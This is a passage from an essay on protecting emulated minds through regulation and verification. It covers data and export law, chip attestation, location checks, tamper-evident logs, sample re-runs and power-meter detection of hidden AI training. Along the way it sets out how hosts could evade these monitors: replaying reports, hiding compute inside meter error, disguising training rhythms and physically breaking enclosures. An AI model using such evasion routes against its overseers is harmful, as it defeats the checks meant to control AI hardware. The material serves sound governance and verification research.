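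Providers may also face conflicting orders. The law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* explains that a provider can ask an American court to cancel a demand if complying risks breaking another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. As of 2026, the European Union has no such agreement. A cloud company in Frankfurt could therefore have to choose between an American order to hand over a saved state and a European rule against doing so.

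The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations established in the Union, wherever they process personal data. It also covers foreign organisations that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. A mouse has no personal data under the GDPR. An emulated human's memories of living people would be covered, but her own status is unclear. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, scanning would have destroyed her brain, and no court has had to decide whether she counts as a living person.

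The GDPR's limits on sending data abroad may be the most useful part to copy. Organisations can generally send personal data to another country only if the European Commission has found its protection adequate or other safeguards apply. A similar law could allow an emulation's saved state to be sent only to countries that inspect emulations properly. But a finding of adequacy may not last. Tech Policy Press' *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (2026) predicts that European courts will decide whether the current arrangement with the United States survives. Enforcement is also weaker against companies with no European business to lose. When the Dutch regulator fined the American face-recognition company Clearview AI 30.5 million euros in 2024, it said that earlier European fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

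The European Union's AI Act also applies to some companies abroad, including those whose systems produce output that people use in the Union. It came into force in 2024, and its duties are still taking effect in stages. The Act aims to protect people from AI systems and does not aim to protect the systems. It also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so most emulated laboratory mice would fall outside it even if a court classed emulations as AI systems.

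But regulating what people can use or sell is promising, and the European Union has already done this to protect animals. Since 2013 it has banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals to meet its rules, wherever the tests took place. In 2016 its Court of Justice held that the ban can also cover tests done to meet another country's rules, if the company relies on the results to show that the product is safe. Under a similar rule, regulators could refuse drug data from emulated animals whose host had not allowed inspections. The rule would not affect a host who sold nothing in Europe or tormented emulated mice for amusement. Private bodies may also be reluctant to help. Speaking of Research reports that when the campaign group PETA asked the *Journal of Neurophysiology* to reject work from Logothetis's Chinese laboratory, its editor replied that authors anywhere could submit papers if they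 met the journal's ethical standards.

Export controls could forbid a host from sending a saved state abroad. American controls already treat sending restricted software over a network as an export. In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numbers that determine what a model does. The government withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. American controls on the most advanced AI chips date from 2022 and remain in 2026, though the government has changed them several times. These controls mainly protect national security, but export rules can serve other aims. The European Union, for example, bans exports of equipment made for torture. A ban on exporting saved states would deter a company with much to lose, but it would do little against someone willing to send one encrypted file among thousands,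 and it couldn't recall a copy that had already left.

Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's inspections. The European Union and the United States do this for factories that make human medicines. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accept each other's chemical safety tests if national inspectors have checked the laboratories, but those inspectors look mainly at the quality of the data. For a mind split between Dublin and Frankfurt, two inspectorates could visit at the same time and combine their findings. But such a treaty needs standards that both sides trust, and *Visualizing advances in the future of primate neuroscience research* (2022) notes that no universally accepted rules exist even for research on living primates. A host could also move to a country that had not joined.

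### What a few strict countries could do alone

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) address a similar problem with advanced AI in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want governments to place duties on the companies that supply computing power, but warn that AI work will move to places with looser oversight unless many countries take part. Their plan relies on the most advanced AI needing data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford.

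Those data centres are in few countries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15%, although its list covered only a fraction of the world total. Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to make them. In principle, the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could sell chips only to buyers who accepted welfare inspections, perhaps with chips that report their location. But governments have used this power for security and trade, and they seem unlikely to risk a dispute with a large customer to protect emulated mice.

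How much this concentration would help depends on the size of the mind. A human emulation of 8,000 terabytes would need nearly 30,000 of the largest current chips just to hold it in memory. Very few places could run one, and an American rule alone would cover a large share of them. An emulated person who could choose her own jurisdiction would have the same few places to choose from. The advantage to regulators would shrink as memory became cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated in 2008 that the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold about every five years. At that rate, the same memory would cost a hundredth as much after a decade.

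An emulated mouse that needs 8 terabytes of memory would take only about 30 of the same chips, and fewer on Zanichelli and colleagues' lower memory estimate. Almost any country has somewhere to run it, so this kind of control wouldn't work. Strict countries would probably protect more mice by controlling what hosts can sell. A laboratory with a hundred chips and no inspectors nearby could treat its mice however it liked, but if it was testing a drug for European patients, the drug company would eventually have to show the data to a European regulator.

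## Can hardware prove which mind is running, and how?

A regulator who accepted drug data from emulated mice would want to know that the host had run the mice it declared, with an approved welfare monitor switched on. The host could state this on a form, but an inspector would have no cages to check the form against. Better evidence could come from trusted hardware, a chip built so that its owner cannot read its secrets or alter its behaviour undetected. In remote attestation, such a chip signs a statement of which software it is running, and an outsider can check the statement. Cloud customers already use this to confirm that a rented server is running their program unaltered.

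### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret in the factory, for instance by fusing a random number into the silicon. Some designs instead derive the secret from tiny accidental differences between chips, as *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) describes. The chip uses this secret to make a private key for signing messages. The key should never leave the chip, so that nobody else can produce its signature. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key, which lets anyone check the signature.

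When the machine starts, it measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement here is a cryptographic fingerprint, like the one a court could take of a saved state. *SoK* (2022), a survey of trusted hardware, describes a chain in which a small piece of trusted code measures the next component, which may measure another, until the chain reaches the program that matters. Many machines fold the results into a single number. If r is the number so far, c is the next component and H is the fingerprint function, the new number is

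r′ = H(r, H(c))

Changing one character in any component, or loading two components in a different order, changes the final r completely. The host can't set r to a value it chooses, because the only operation the chip allows on r is adding another measurement.

To check the machine, an inspectorate sends it a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs r and the nonce together and returns the signed report. Without the nonce, a host could collect a good report on Monday, load different software and send Monday's report again on Friday. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls this a replay attack. The inspectorate also has to check that the right nonce came back. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a weakness of this kind in Veraison, an open-source project that writes software for checking reports.

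Finally, the inspectorate checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for r on a list of approved values. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, separates the body that appraises a report from the body that acts on the result. This separation, which *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) considers important, would let one technical laboratory check reports for an animal inspectorate, a drug regulator and a court.

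Custodians can also use the result to control whether a mind runs at all. According to *TrustMee* (2026), after a successful check, a client can safely send secrets to the attested machine without trusting its operator. Custodians could therefore encrypt a mind's saved state and release the key only to a machine that had proved it was running the approved monitor. A host could still copy the encrypted file to an ordinary server, but it couldn't run the mind there.

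This would be much faster than fully homomorphic encryption, because the chip decrypts the mind internally and runs it at close to ordinary speed. The monitor can also report what it finds, which a monitor running under homomorphic encryption can't do. But secrecy then depends on the chip remaining intact as well as on mathematics.

### What a regulator would want attested

Computer scientists developed attestation to protect programs and data, so applying it to emulated minds is an extrapolation. A welfare regulator would probably have five questions.

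| Question | What current processors can attest | What someone would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Which saved state did the mind start from? | The file's fingerprint, if an approved program takes it while loading the file | A register of approved states |
| How many instances are running? | Which program is running on a particular chip, but not normally how many copies | A way to tell copies apart |
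| What is the speed factor? | Nothing directly, since no chip measures subjective time | A program that counts updates |
| Is a welfare monitor active? | That the machine loaded one | A link between the monitor and the emulation that the host can't break |
| Where is the machine? | A rough location, on some chips | Wider use and better protection for the chip's key |

A fingerprint identifies a saved state exactly, but it stops matching once the mind is running, because every update changes the state. The regulator would therefore approve the starting file and the program, and rely on the program to report any states saved later. The program could also maintain the hardware counter that exposes rewinding. If a host edited a single synapse, the new fingerprint would have nothing in common with the old one, so an official couldn't tell a trivial edit from a different animal by comparing fingerprints.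 An approved list would at least exclude both until someone had inspected them.

Counting instances is harder because identical copies of a program have identical measurements. *SinClave* (2023) proposes hardware-assisted "singletons", copies that a verifier can tell apart. An inspectorate could give each singleton a register number before releasing the key to its saved state.

An emulated mouse also needs several chips, so the inspectorate has to know which chips are working on the same mouse. NVIDIA (2025), the largest maker of AI chips, lists protected modes for a single chip and for a server with eight Hopper-generation chips. Eight of the larger Hopper chips hold about 1.1 terabytes, barely enough for the smallest estimated size of a mouse emulation. NVIDIA has since announced protection for racks of 72 newer Vera Rubin chips, which would have room for an 8-terabyte mouse emulation.

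The speed factor needs no new chip, because the inspectorate can use its own clock. Suppose an approved program counts its updates and includes the count in each signed report. The inspectorate challenges the machine at times T₁ and T₂ and receives the counts N₁ and N₂. If each update stands for δ of subjective time, the average speed factor between the challenges is

k = (N₂ − N₁)δ / (T₂ − T₁)

With updates of a tenth of a millisecond, a count that rises by 600,000 in one minute gives k = 1. A rise of 600 million gives k = 1,000, which means the mouse has lived through almost 17 hours in that minute. A host could make the average look harmless by running the mouse very fast for a few seconds and pausing it for the rest of the minute. N₂ − N₁ would still give the right total of subjective time, which is the most important figure for the register.

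A measurement can show that the machine loaded an approved monitor, but a host might connect that monitor to a recording of a contented mouse. Putting the emulator and the monitor into a single measured program would be safer. The monitor would read the same memory that the update rule writes to, and the emulator would stop if the monitor did. Programmers could write this program for current processors, but someone competent would need to check the code.

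Attestation also makes frequent checks practical. An inspectorate could challenge every registered machine at random moments, about once a minute on average, or 525,600 times a year. At k = 1,000, around 526 challenges would arrive during a subjective year of mistreatment, and a machine running unapproved software at the time couldn't answer them properly. At k = 1,000,000, the chance that even one arrives falls to 41%. But many servers contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, whose signed reports include a count of restarts. If a host restarted the machine with different software between two challenges, the next report would show that the count had jumped, no matter how fast the host had run the mouse.

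### Where the chip is

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of t milliseconds puts the chip within 100t kilometres of the landmark. If a landmark in Dublin gets a reply in three milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres and can't be in Frankfurt. A cautious inspectorate would allow for radio links, which carry signals about 1.5 times as fast, and use 450 kilometres. The host can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but it can't make the signal travel faster than light.

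*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of this method on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA's own software, Fleet Intelligence, has used network delays and other data from the chips to estimate their location. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a program that customers install on their own servers to monitor power, temperature, faults and chip integrity. When NVIDIA first offered it, Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part and that the software could not switch a chip off.

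On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the software would no longer be optional for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA will also send people to check that chips are still where they should be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has given no timetable, and that knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it.

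Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software wouldn't reveal which mind was running either. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* explains that the software's attestation checks whether the chips have approved firmware, the basic software that operates the hardware. A chip can pass this check while running an emulated mouse that is being tortured.

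American law may soon require a system of this kind. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a means of detecting diversion to countries such as China. Its sponsor introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the bill to the annual defence package to give it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

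In March, an industry group called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

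The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows alternatives to electronic tracking: periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that keep control of the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's March version still specifies only "periodic" audits. Owners could move chips before an expected audit, so Rehman thinks audits should happen at random or at very short notice. The Act also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where a large share of hosts would probably be.

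### Chips sealed in with a supervisor

A location check doesn't limit what the host does in the permitted place. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that could prove how their owners use them and, if governments wished, block forbidden work. Their main concern is that states racing to build dangerous AI can't check one another's promises.

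In this design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the signing key. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

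The guarantee processor issues signed "receipts" that record what data the chip processed and how. Petrie and colleagues intend them for AI training, but they mention that a simulation also applies rules to a starting state to get the next one, as an emulation does. A receipt for an emulated mouse could therefore include the fingerprint of its starting state, the update rule and the number of updates. Software could combine the receipts from thirty chips into a single statement, such as "this mouse lived for 40 subjective days with monitor version 3 active", without revealing the laboratory's data.

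Their designs for controlling AI models may be even more useful against copying. Each sealed chip could log what it sent and to which chips, and could encrypt a model so that only particular sealed chips could open it. If saved states were encrypted the same way, a host could copy the file freely but run it only on approved hardware, a restriction that tags and headcounts can't impose. An inspectorate that moved a mind to a sanctuary would also have some reason to believe that the old host couldn't start it again.

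Owners might accept such rules voluntarily, or governments might impose them. For example, the guarantee processor could require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the update didn't arrive. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the owner to a group of states control the rules, and they acknowledge that such a worldwide system could be abused. The danger is serious for emulated people, because whoever wrote the rules could stop them from running.

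None of this is a finished product yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules "conceptual". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers cheaper versions, including firmware-only changes and parts that could be added to existing servers. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection.

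Petrie and colleagues suggest letting small groups of chips run without a licence, since a group too small to train a dangerous AI model can be presumed safe. This exemption would work badly for welfare. An emulated mouse on thirty chips could easily qualify, but its pain doesn't depend on how many chips it occupies, so a welfare rule would have to be based on what the chips were computing. A human emulation on nearly 30,000 chips would be much more likely to fall under the AI rules.

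No one seems to have proposed in detail yet how to use any of these systems to protect emulated minds. Petrie and colleagues don't discuss welfare, and the supporters of the Chip Security Act want to stop smuggling. Eckersley and Sandberg discussed computer security because of dangers to human society, such as the theft of processor time to run emulations. A blog post, Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations*, comes closest. Its author wants to prevent "hell simulations" and hopes that the mathematical principles of computer security will also apply to conscious programs, but calls these steps very tentative.

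### What a genuine report can leave out

Suppose two machines run the same approved program from the same saved state, but one emulated mouse receives the smell of food and the other electric shocks. The machines' reports will be identical unless they cover inputs as well as software. The regulator could approve the virtual cage along with the brain, but experimenters need to do new things to their mice, so no list could include every input in advance. The regulator would have to rely on the monitor for inputs that aren't on the list.

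Petrie and colleagues recognise a similar limit. A chip can distinguish good uses from bad ones only if the computations differ, and software that searches for security holes performs the same computations whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Welfare is a more favourable case, at least for functionalists, because on their view a mouse in pain and a contented mouse must differ somewhere inside the machine, whatever the host intends.

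Attestation also covers only registered machines, so inspectors need other evidence, such as logs and electricity use, to find unregistered servers.

The inspectorate also has to trust the manufacturer, because a signature is reliable only if the manufacturer has correctly certified that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A dishonest employee could certify a key that the host had made itself, or a government could order the company to do so. NVIDIA both makes the chips and runs a service that checks their reports. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs, monitoring the factories and taking sample chips apart to compare them with the designs. That would be expensive, and governments seem unlikely to pay for it to protect emulated mice. They might pay for it to control AI, and a welfare inspectorate could then use the same chips.

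### When the suspect owns the building

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated attestation on commercial processors. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that the attacks affected protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, because both considered such attacks outside what they had promised to protect against. Intel advised anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and said that owners can show which platforms they control. AMD did issue updates for a separate flaw from December 2025, although it also required physical access and fell outside the company's stated protection, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

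The companies' position is reasonable for many of their customers. A bank that rents a server from a large cloud company worries mostly about hackers and other tenants, and it can expect the cloud company to keep strangers out of the machine room. But welfare inspection exists because the host itself may be mistreating the minds. The host owns the machines, has the keys to the room and can work on the hardware for months without anyone watching. If the inspectorate followed Intel's advice to find out who has physical control, it would find that the host it suspects does.

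A single failure could also be permanent. Suppose thirty approved machines can each open a saved state, and each independently has a 1% chance that somebody will break its protection during the year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Once the host has an unencrypted copy, it can run the mind on ordinary servers, and updating the approved machines won't get the copy back.

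One remedy is to keep the people who use the mind from controlling the hardware. Funders could require a laboratory to run its emulated mice in an independent data centre, where laboratory staff couldn't touch the machines. The laboratory and the data centre's operator might collude, but an operator with thousands of other customers would have much to lose. If the laboratory insisted on using its own machines, the inspectorate could put them in locked cabinets and control the seals and cameras itself.

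Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions of their system would still need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are. Inspectors would check serial numbers, seals and enclosures, preferably without warning. They could do this even if the host had paused its emulated mice, and rewinding a mouse to an earlier state would not repair a broken seal.

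## Can logs and meters reveal what a host leaves out?

Seals and attested chips give an inspector some reason to trust particular machines. The inspector also needs records to find out what the host did with those machines between visits. The host would normally write those records, and once it has rewound or deleted an emulated mouse, there may be nothing left to check them against.

A dishonest host could write a false entry, alter a true one later, or leave an event out. Cryptography is good at exposing later alterations, and inspectors can look for false entries by checking a sample. But no one can detect an omission by reading the log alone, because a log that leaves out an hour of torture is the same as the log of a host that never inflicted it.

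### Chaining the entries together

An audit log is a record of events built so that an outsider can detect later changes to it. The usual method links the entries with cryptographic fingerprints, much as a machine folds its software measurements into one number. Suppose a host's log for one day has three entries:

- e₁: 09:00, started 20 mice from saved state A
- e₂: 11:30, rewound all 20 mice to saved state A
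- e₃: 17:00, deleted all 20 mice

If H is the fingerprint function, the host calculates

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

In the evening the host sends h₃ to the inspectorate, which publishes it. If the host later deletes the entry about rewinding, the chain ends in H(h₁, e₃), which doesn't match the published number. Changing "20" to "2" in that entry changes h₂ and therefore h₃. The host can recalculate the whole chain, but it can't change a number that other people already have. Publication also stops the host from showing one log to the inspectorate and another to a drug regulator.

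An inspector checking one old entry in a simple chain has to recalculate every fingerprint after it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) arranged the fingerprints in a tree instead, so proving that an entry is still present in a log of a million takes about 20 fingerprints. Their system recorded more than 1,750 events a second. If a host ran a mouse at 1,000 times ordinary speed and logged one pain reading per subjective second, that mouse alone would use over half that capacity. The host could instead log a single fingerprint for each hour of readings.

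Crosby and Wallach designed their logs for forensic work in general, so using them for welfare is an extrapolation. A welfare log might look like this.

| Event | What the host would record | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Saved state, instance number, time | Signed reports from the chips |
| Pause | Time and number of updates so far | The number of updates when the mind resumes |
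| Copy | Original, new file and destination | Network traffic |
| Speed change | Old and new speed factors | Updates divided by clock time |
| Rewind | The state abandoned and the state restored | A hardware counter |
| Deletion | The file's fingerprint and the reason | Other storage on the site, though a copy may exist elsewhere |
| Monitor reading | Pain markers and the inputs at the time | A fresh calculation from the saved state |

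Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that only events logged before the host turns dishonest are safe from undetected changes. Nobody knows when that happens. They also assume that the clients who submit events to the log are trustworthy. A bank customer would notice a deposit missing from her statement, but an emulated mouse can't report a missing entry, and an emulated person whom the host has rewound wouldn't know that anything was missing.

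### Checking a sample

A host could also write false entries from the start, and chaining would preserve them. To let an inspector check the entries, the host could divide each mind's life into segments and save the state at the start and end of each, along with the inputs and random numbers. The inspector would pick a segment, rerun the mind from the starting state with the recorded inputs and random numbers, and compare the result with the saved end state.

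The idea comes from AI governance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check that companies had trained their AI models as they claimed. Chips would save fingerprints of their memory at random moments, and the company would keep a training record that could account for each fingerprint. Inspectors would re-run randomly chosen stretches of the recorded training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to physics simulations, which inspectors could re-run between two saved states, and a brain emulation has the same structure.

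If a fraction p of the segments are false and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the segments in a log are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the log, so a log with a million segments needs about as many as one with 50,000. An inspector needs more checks to detect a smaller share of false segments. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for data-centre traffic and find that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1%.

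Sampling is therefore likely to catch a host that lies habitually, but likely to miss a rare lie. If one mouse's year is divided into 8,760 one-hour segments and one of them is false, checking 300 segments has only a 3.4% chance of finding it. This matters less for AI training, because a forbidden training run occupies many chips for weeks and leaves evidence on all of them. An hour of torture leaves much less. In Shavit's worked example, each chip takes one snapshot every ten days. At that rate, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of a mouse's thirty chips takes a snapshot during that hour.

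Honest hosts might also fail the check, because small differences between chips make two runs of the same program diverge, and a brain's chaotic activity would magnify those differences. Baker and colleagues suggest either removing the hardware's randomness or working out how much variation to expect. For emulations, keeping the segments short would also help.

Even a log that passes every check can be incomplete. Suppose a host pauses a mouse at midnight, starts a second instance from its saved state, torments that instance until five, deletes it, and then resumes the first mouse. Every segment in the log joins up with the next and re-runs correctly, because the log is an accurate record of the first mouse. It contains no record of the second, even though running the second mouse also required processors.

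### Accounting for every processor

In compute accounting, an inspectorate compares a host's total computing capacity with the work it declares. Suppose a host has 10,000 processors, each real-time emulation needs 10, and the host declares 900 emulations. Those use 9,000 processors, so the remaining 1,000 could be running 100 undeclared emulations.

The host might answer that the other processors were idle. An energy meter could test this, since busy processors usually draw more power. But if the meter-based estimate can be wrong by 5% of the site's capacity, 500 processors could be working undetected, enough for 50 minds. With the same percentage error, a host ten times as large could hide 500 minds.

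Hanson's rule is that the computing power a mind needs rises in proportion to its speed, so those 500 processors can run about 50 subjective years for each year outside. The host could run 50 minds at ordinary speed or, if the hardware allowed it, one mind at 50 times that speed. Compute accounting therefore limits the total subjective time a host can hide, whatever speed it chooses.

The 5% is an assumption, but errors of that size would be easy to make. Baker and colleagues explain that there is no simple way to work out from a chip's power use how much it is computing. Depending on the task, a chip may do from under 1% to about 90% of the work it theoretically could. They mention that Meta saw training speed vary by 1 to 2% with the time of day. In the example, that variation alone would be enough to hide the work of 10 to 20 minds.

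A host could also exaggerate how much computing power its declared work needs. Suppose its engineers secretly find a way to run an emulation on eight processors instead of ten. The 900 declared minds then leave another 1,800 processors free, enough for 225 more minds. Baker and colleagues would counter this by assuming that everyone uses the most efficient methods known. But a host with slower software would have capacity it couldn't account for and might look guilty, so they suggest giving honest operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

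A host could also claim to have run the same job more often than it did. Baker and colleagues would look for near-duplicate jobs and require them to be rare. That rule suits AI companies better than laboratories, which may have good reasons to start hundreds of emulated mice from one saved state.

These methods were built for larger projects. Baker and colleagues want to detect AI projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they would combine meters with chip features, network monitoring, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. A large AI project employs hundreds of people, any of whom might report it, but one researcher with thirty chips could mistreat an emulated mouse without telling anybody.

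### What the power supply gives away

Inspectors can learn more from a meter that records how a chip's power use changes from moment to moment. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. Software learned the patterns in these recordings and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden AI training, including training that Kimpson had disguised. It also caught all 188 episodes hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

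The method needs no examples of forbidden work, which is useful for emulations because nobody has a recording of a secret one. But the inspectorate has to record the permitted work on the host's own machines. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one form of hidden training, and no extra false alarms revealed the problem. A host could similarly run a second mouse while the inspectors recorded the first, so that two mice on a chip would seem normal.

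Nobody has tried this on emulations, and they may be harder to tell apart than the tasks in the experiment. Training an AI model and using one are different kinds of computation, while an emulated mouse runs on the same update rule whether it is contented or tormented. The probe could plausibly find a mouse running on a chip that should be idle, but it is much less likely to show how the mouse is feeling.

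Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter for a whole building. AI training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. In computer-generated data, their software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could hide training by varying the work in each cycle, but in small experiments this took roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

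An emulation may have no such rhythm. If it makes ten thousand updates per subjective second, a building's meter is far too slow to follow them. The host could also break up any slower pattern with random pauses, which would only make the run take longer. Disguising the pattern in AI training interferes with learning, but an emulation has no equivalent penalty.

Chomanski suggests that energy use might expose clandestine emulation laboratories. He imagines competing agencies that emulated people pay for protection and that would profit from finding people who needed it. This method could work for human emulations. Kimpson and colleagues use a model that allows about 1.1 kilowatts for a chip at full power, including overheads. At that rate, a human emulation on nearly 30,000 chips would draw about 33 megawatts, as much as a town. But a mouse emulation on thirty chips would draw 33 kilowatts,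 less than many roadside chargers for electric cars, so an electricity company would have no reason to investigate.

Network traffic may also reveal what a host leaves out. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that fingerprint everything entering or leaving a data centre, while the operator keeps the data in case an inspector asks for it. A host that sent out an 8-terabyte mouse emulation would have to account for the traffic. But the design is mainly meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving. This is less useful for welfare inspection, because the result of a painful drug trial may be a single number, and someone who torments mice for amusement has no results to send. The proposal also doesn't try to find undeclared machines.

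### The cost of running it again

When inspectors re-run part of an AI model's training, the main drawback is the computing time it takes. But if they re-run an hour in which an emulated mouse was in pain, and Duplication is right, they cause a second hour of pain.

The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* describes a similar problem. A computer repeatedly simulates a man called John Smith being tortured for ten seconds. In the next version, the computer has stored every step on disk and loads the steps back into memory instead of recalculating them. Then somebody encrypts the stored steps and loses the key. In the last version, the encryption is so thorough that the computer is only writing random bytes. The post confidently treats torturing John as wrong and writing random bytes as harmless, but leaves unresolved where the wrong stops.

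Several readers drew the line between calculating the steps and loading them, because the torture happened when the computer worked out John's states. One was fairly confident that every new calculation would make John relive the experience, and leaned towards adding the harms together, though with conflicting intuitions. The discussion isn't about auditing, but one can infer from it that inspectors can probably read stored states without hurting anyone, while re-running a painful segment may repeat the harm. Giving an emulated mouse a virtual painkiller first wouldn't help, because it would change the calculation the inspectors were trying to check.

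The danger is smaller than it first seems, because the inspector uses the inputs the host declared, and so repeats severe pain only where the host has admitted to it. Suppose the host gave a mouse electric shocks but declared a quiet hour. The inspector's copy of the mouse then has a quiet hour, provided it wasn't already in pain at the start, and finishes in a different state from the one on file. That mismatch exposes the lie without repeating the shocks.

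If inspectors re-ran only the segments that the host declares painless, a host could declare a mildly painful procedure and carry out a severe one, knowing that nobody would check. Shorter segments are a better solution because the chance of finding a false segment depends on how many the inspector checks, not on how long they are. Checking 300 one-hour segments creates 300 hours of experience, while checking 300 one-second segments creates five minutes. However, shorter segments require more storage. Saving an 8-terabyte emulated mouse every subjective second would take 28,800 terabytes per subjective hour, or about half that if its wiring stayed the same and the host saved the wiring only once.

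An inspector could also check parts of an emulated brain that are too small to feel anything. Baker and colleagues mention re-running individual small programs on a chip instead of a whole stretch of training. For an emulation, the inspector could pick one neuron, feed it the signals that the host recorded from its neighbours and see whether it fires at the times recorded in the log. Storing whether each of a mouse's 70 million neurons fired in each millisecond would take about 32 terabytes per subjective hour before compression. The inspector could test a few thousand neurons separately, mostly in the pain pathways, without running a whole mouse brain. This method works best for simple models, whose neurons follow local rules. It would miss chemical signals that spread through the brain unless the host recorded those too.

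Another possibility is a program that reaches the same result by a shortcut. The blog post *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* considers whether a self-aware being inside a simulation would still come to life if the software combined or skipped some of the steps. If so, the shortcut might also hurt the mouse.

### Proofs that need no second run

Cryptographers have a more general way to check a computation without re-running it. A host can produce a short mathematical proof that a program turned a particular starting state into a particular final state, either while running the program or afterwards from a full record of the run. An inspector can check the proof quickly, and some kinds of proof reveal nothing else about the data. A host could use one to show that a mouse's pain markers stayed below a permitted level for the whole of a declared experiment.

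Producing the proof might raise the puzzle about John Smith again, because the computer has to process a record of the mouse's pain. This processing seems closer to reading stored states than to running the mouse, since it checks relations between steps the computer has already worked out. But if the host hasn't kept a full record, it has to run the mouse again to make one.

In 2023 Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for large AI training runs and hoped for other checks that would avoid re-running them, mainly to save money. Proofs have since become more efficient, especially for neural networks. Still, by rough estimates up to 2025, proving a computation with a general-purpose system takes ten thousand to a million times as much computing as running it. At ten thousand times, the thirty chips that ran an emulated mouse for one minute would need about a week to prove what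 happened in that minute. A laboratory might accept that overhead for a few randomly chosen seconds, but not for a whole experiment. The signed receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose for trusted hardware would need far less computing, but they depend on nobody having tampered with the chip.

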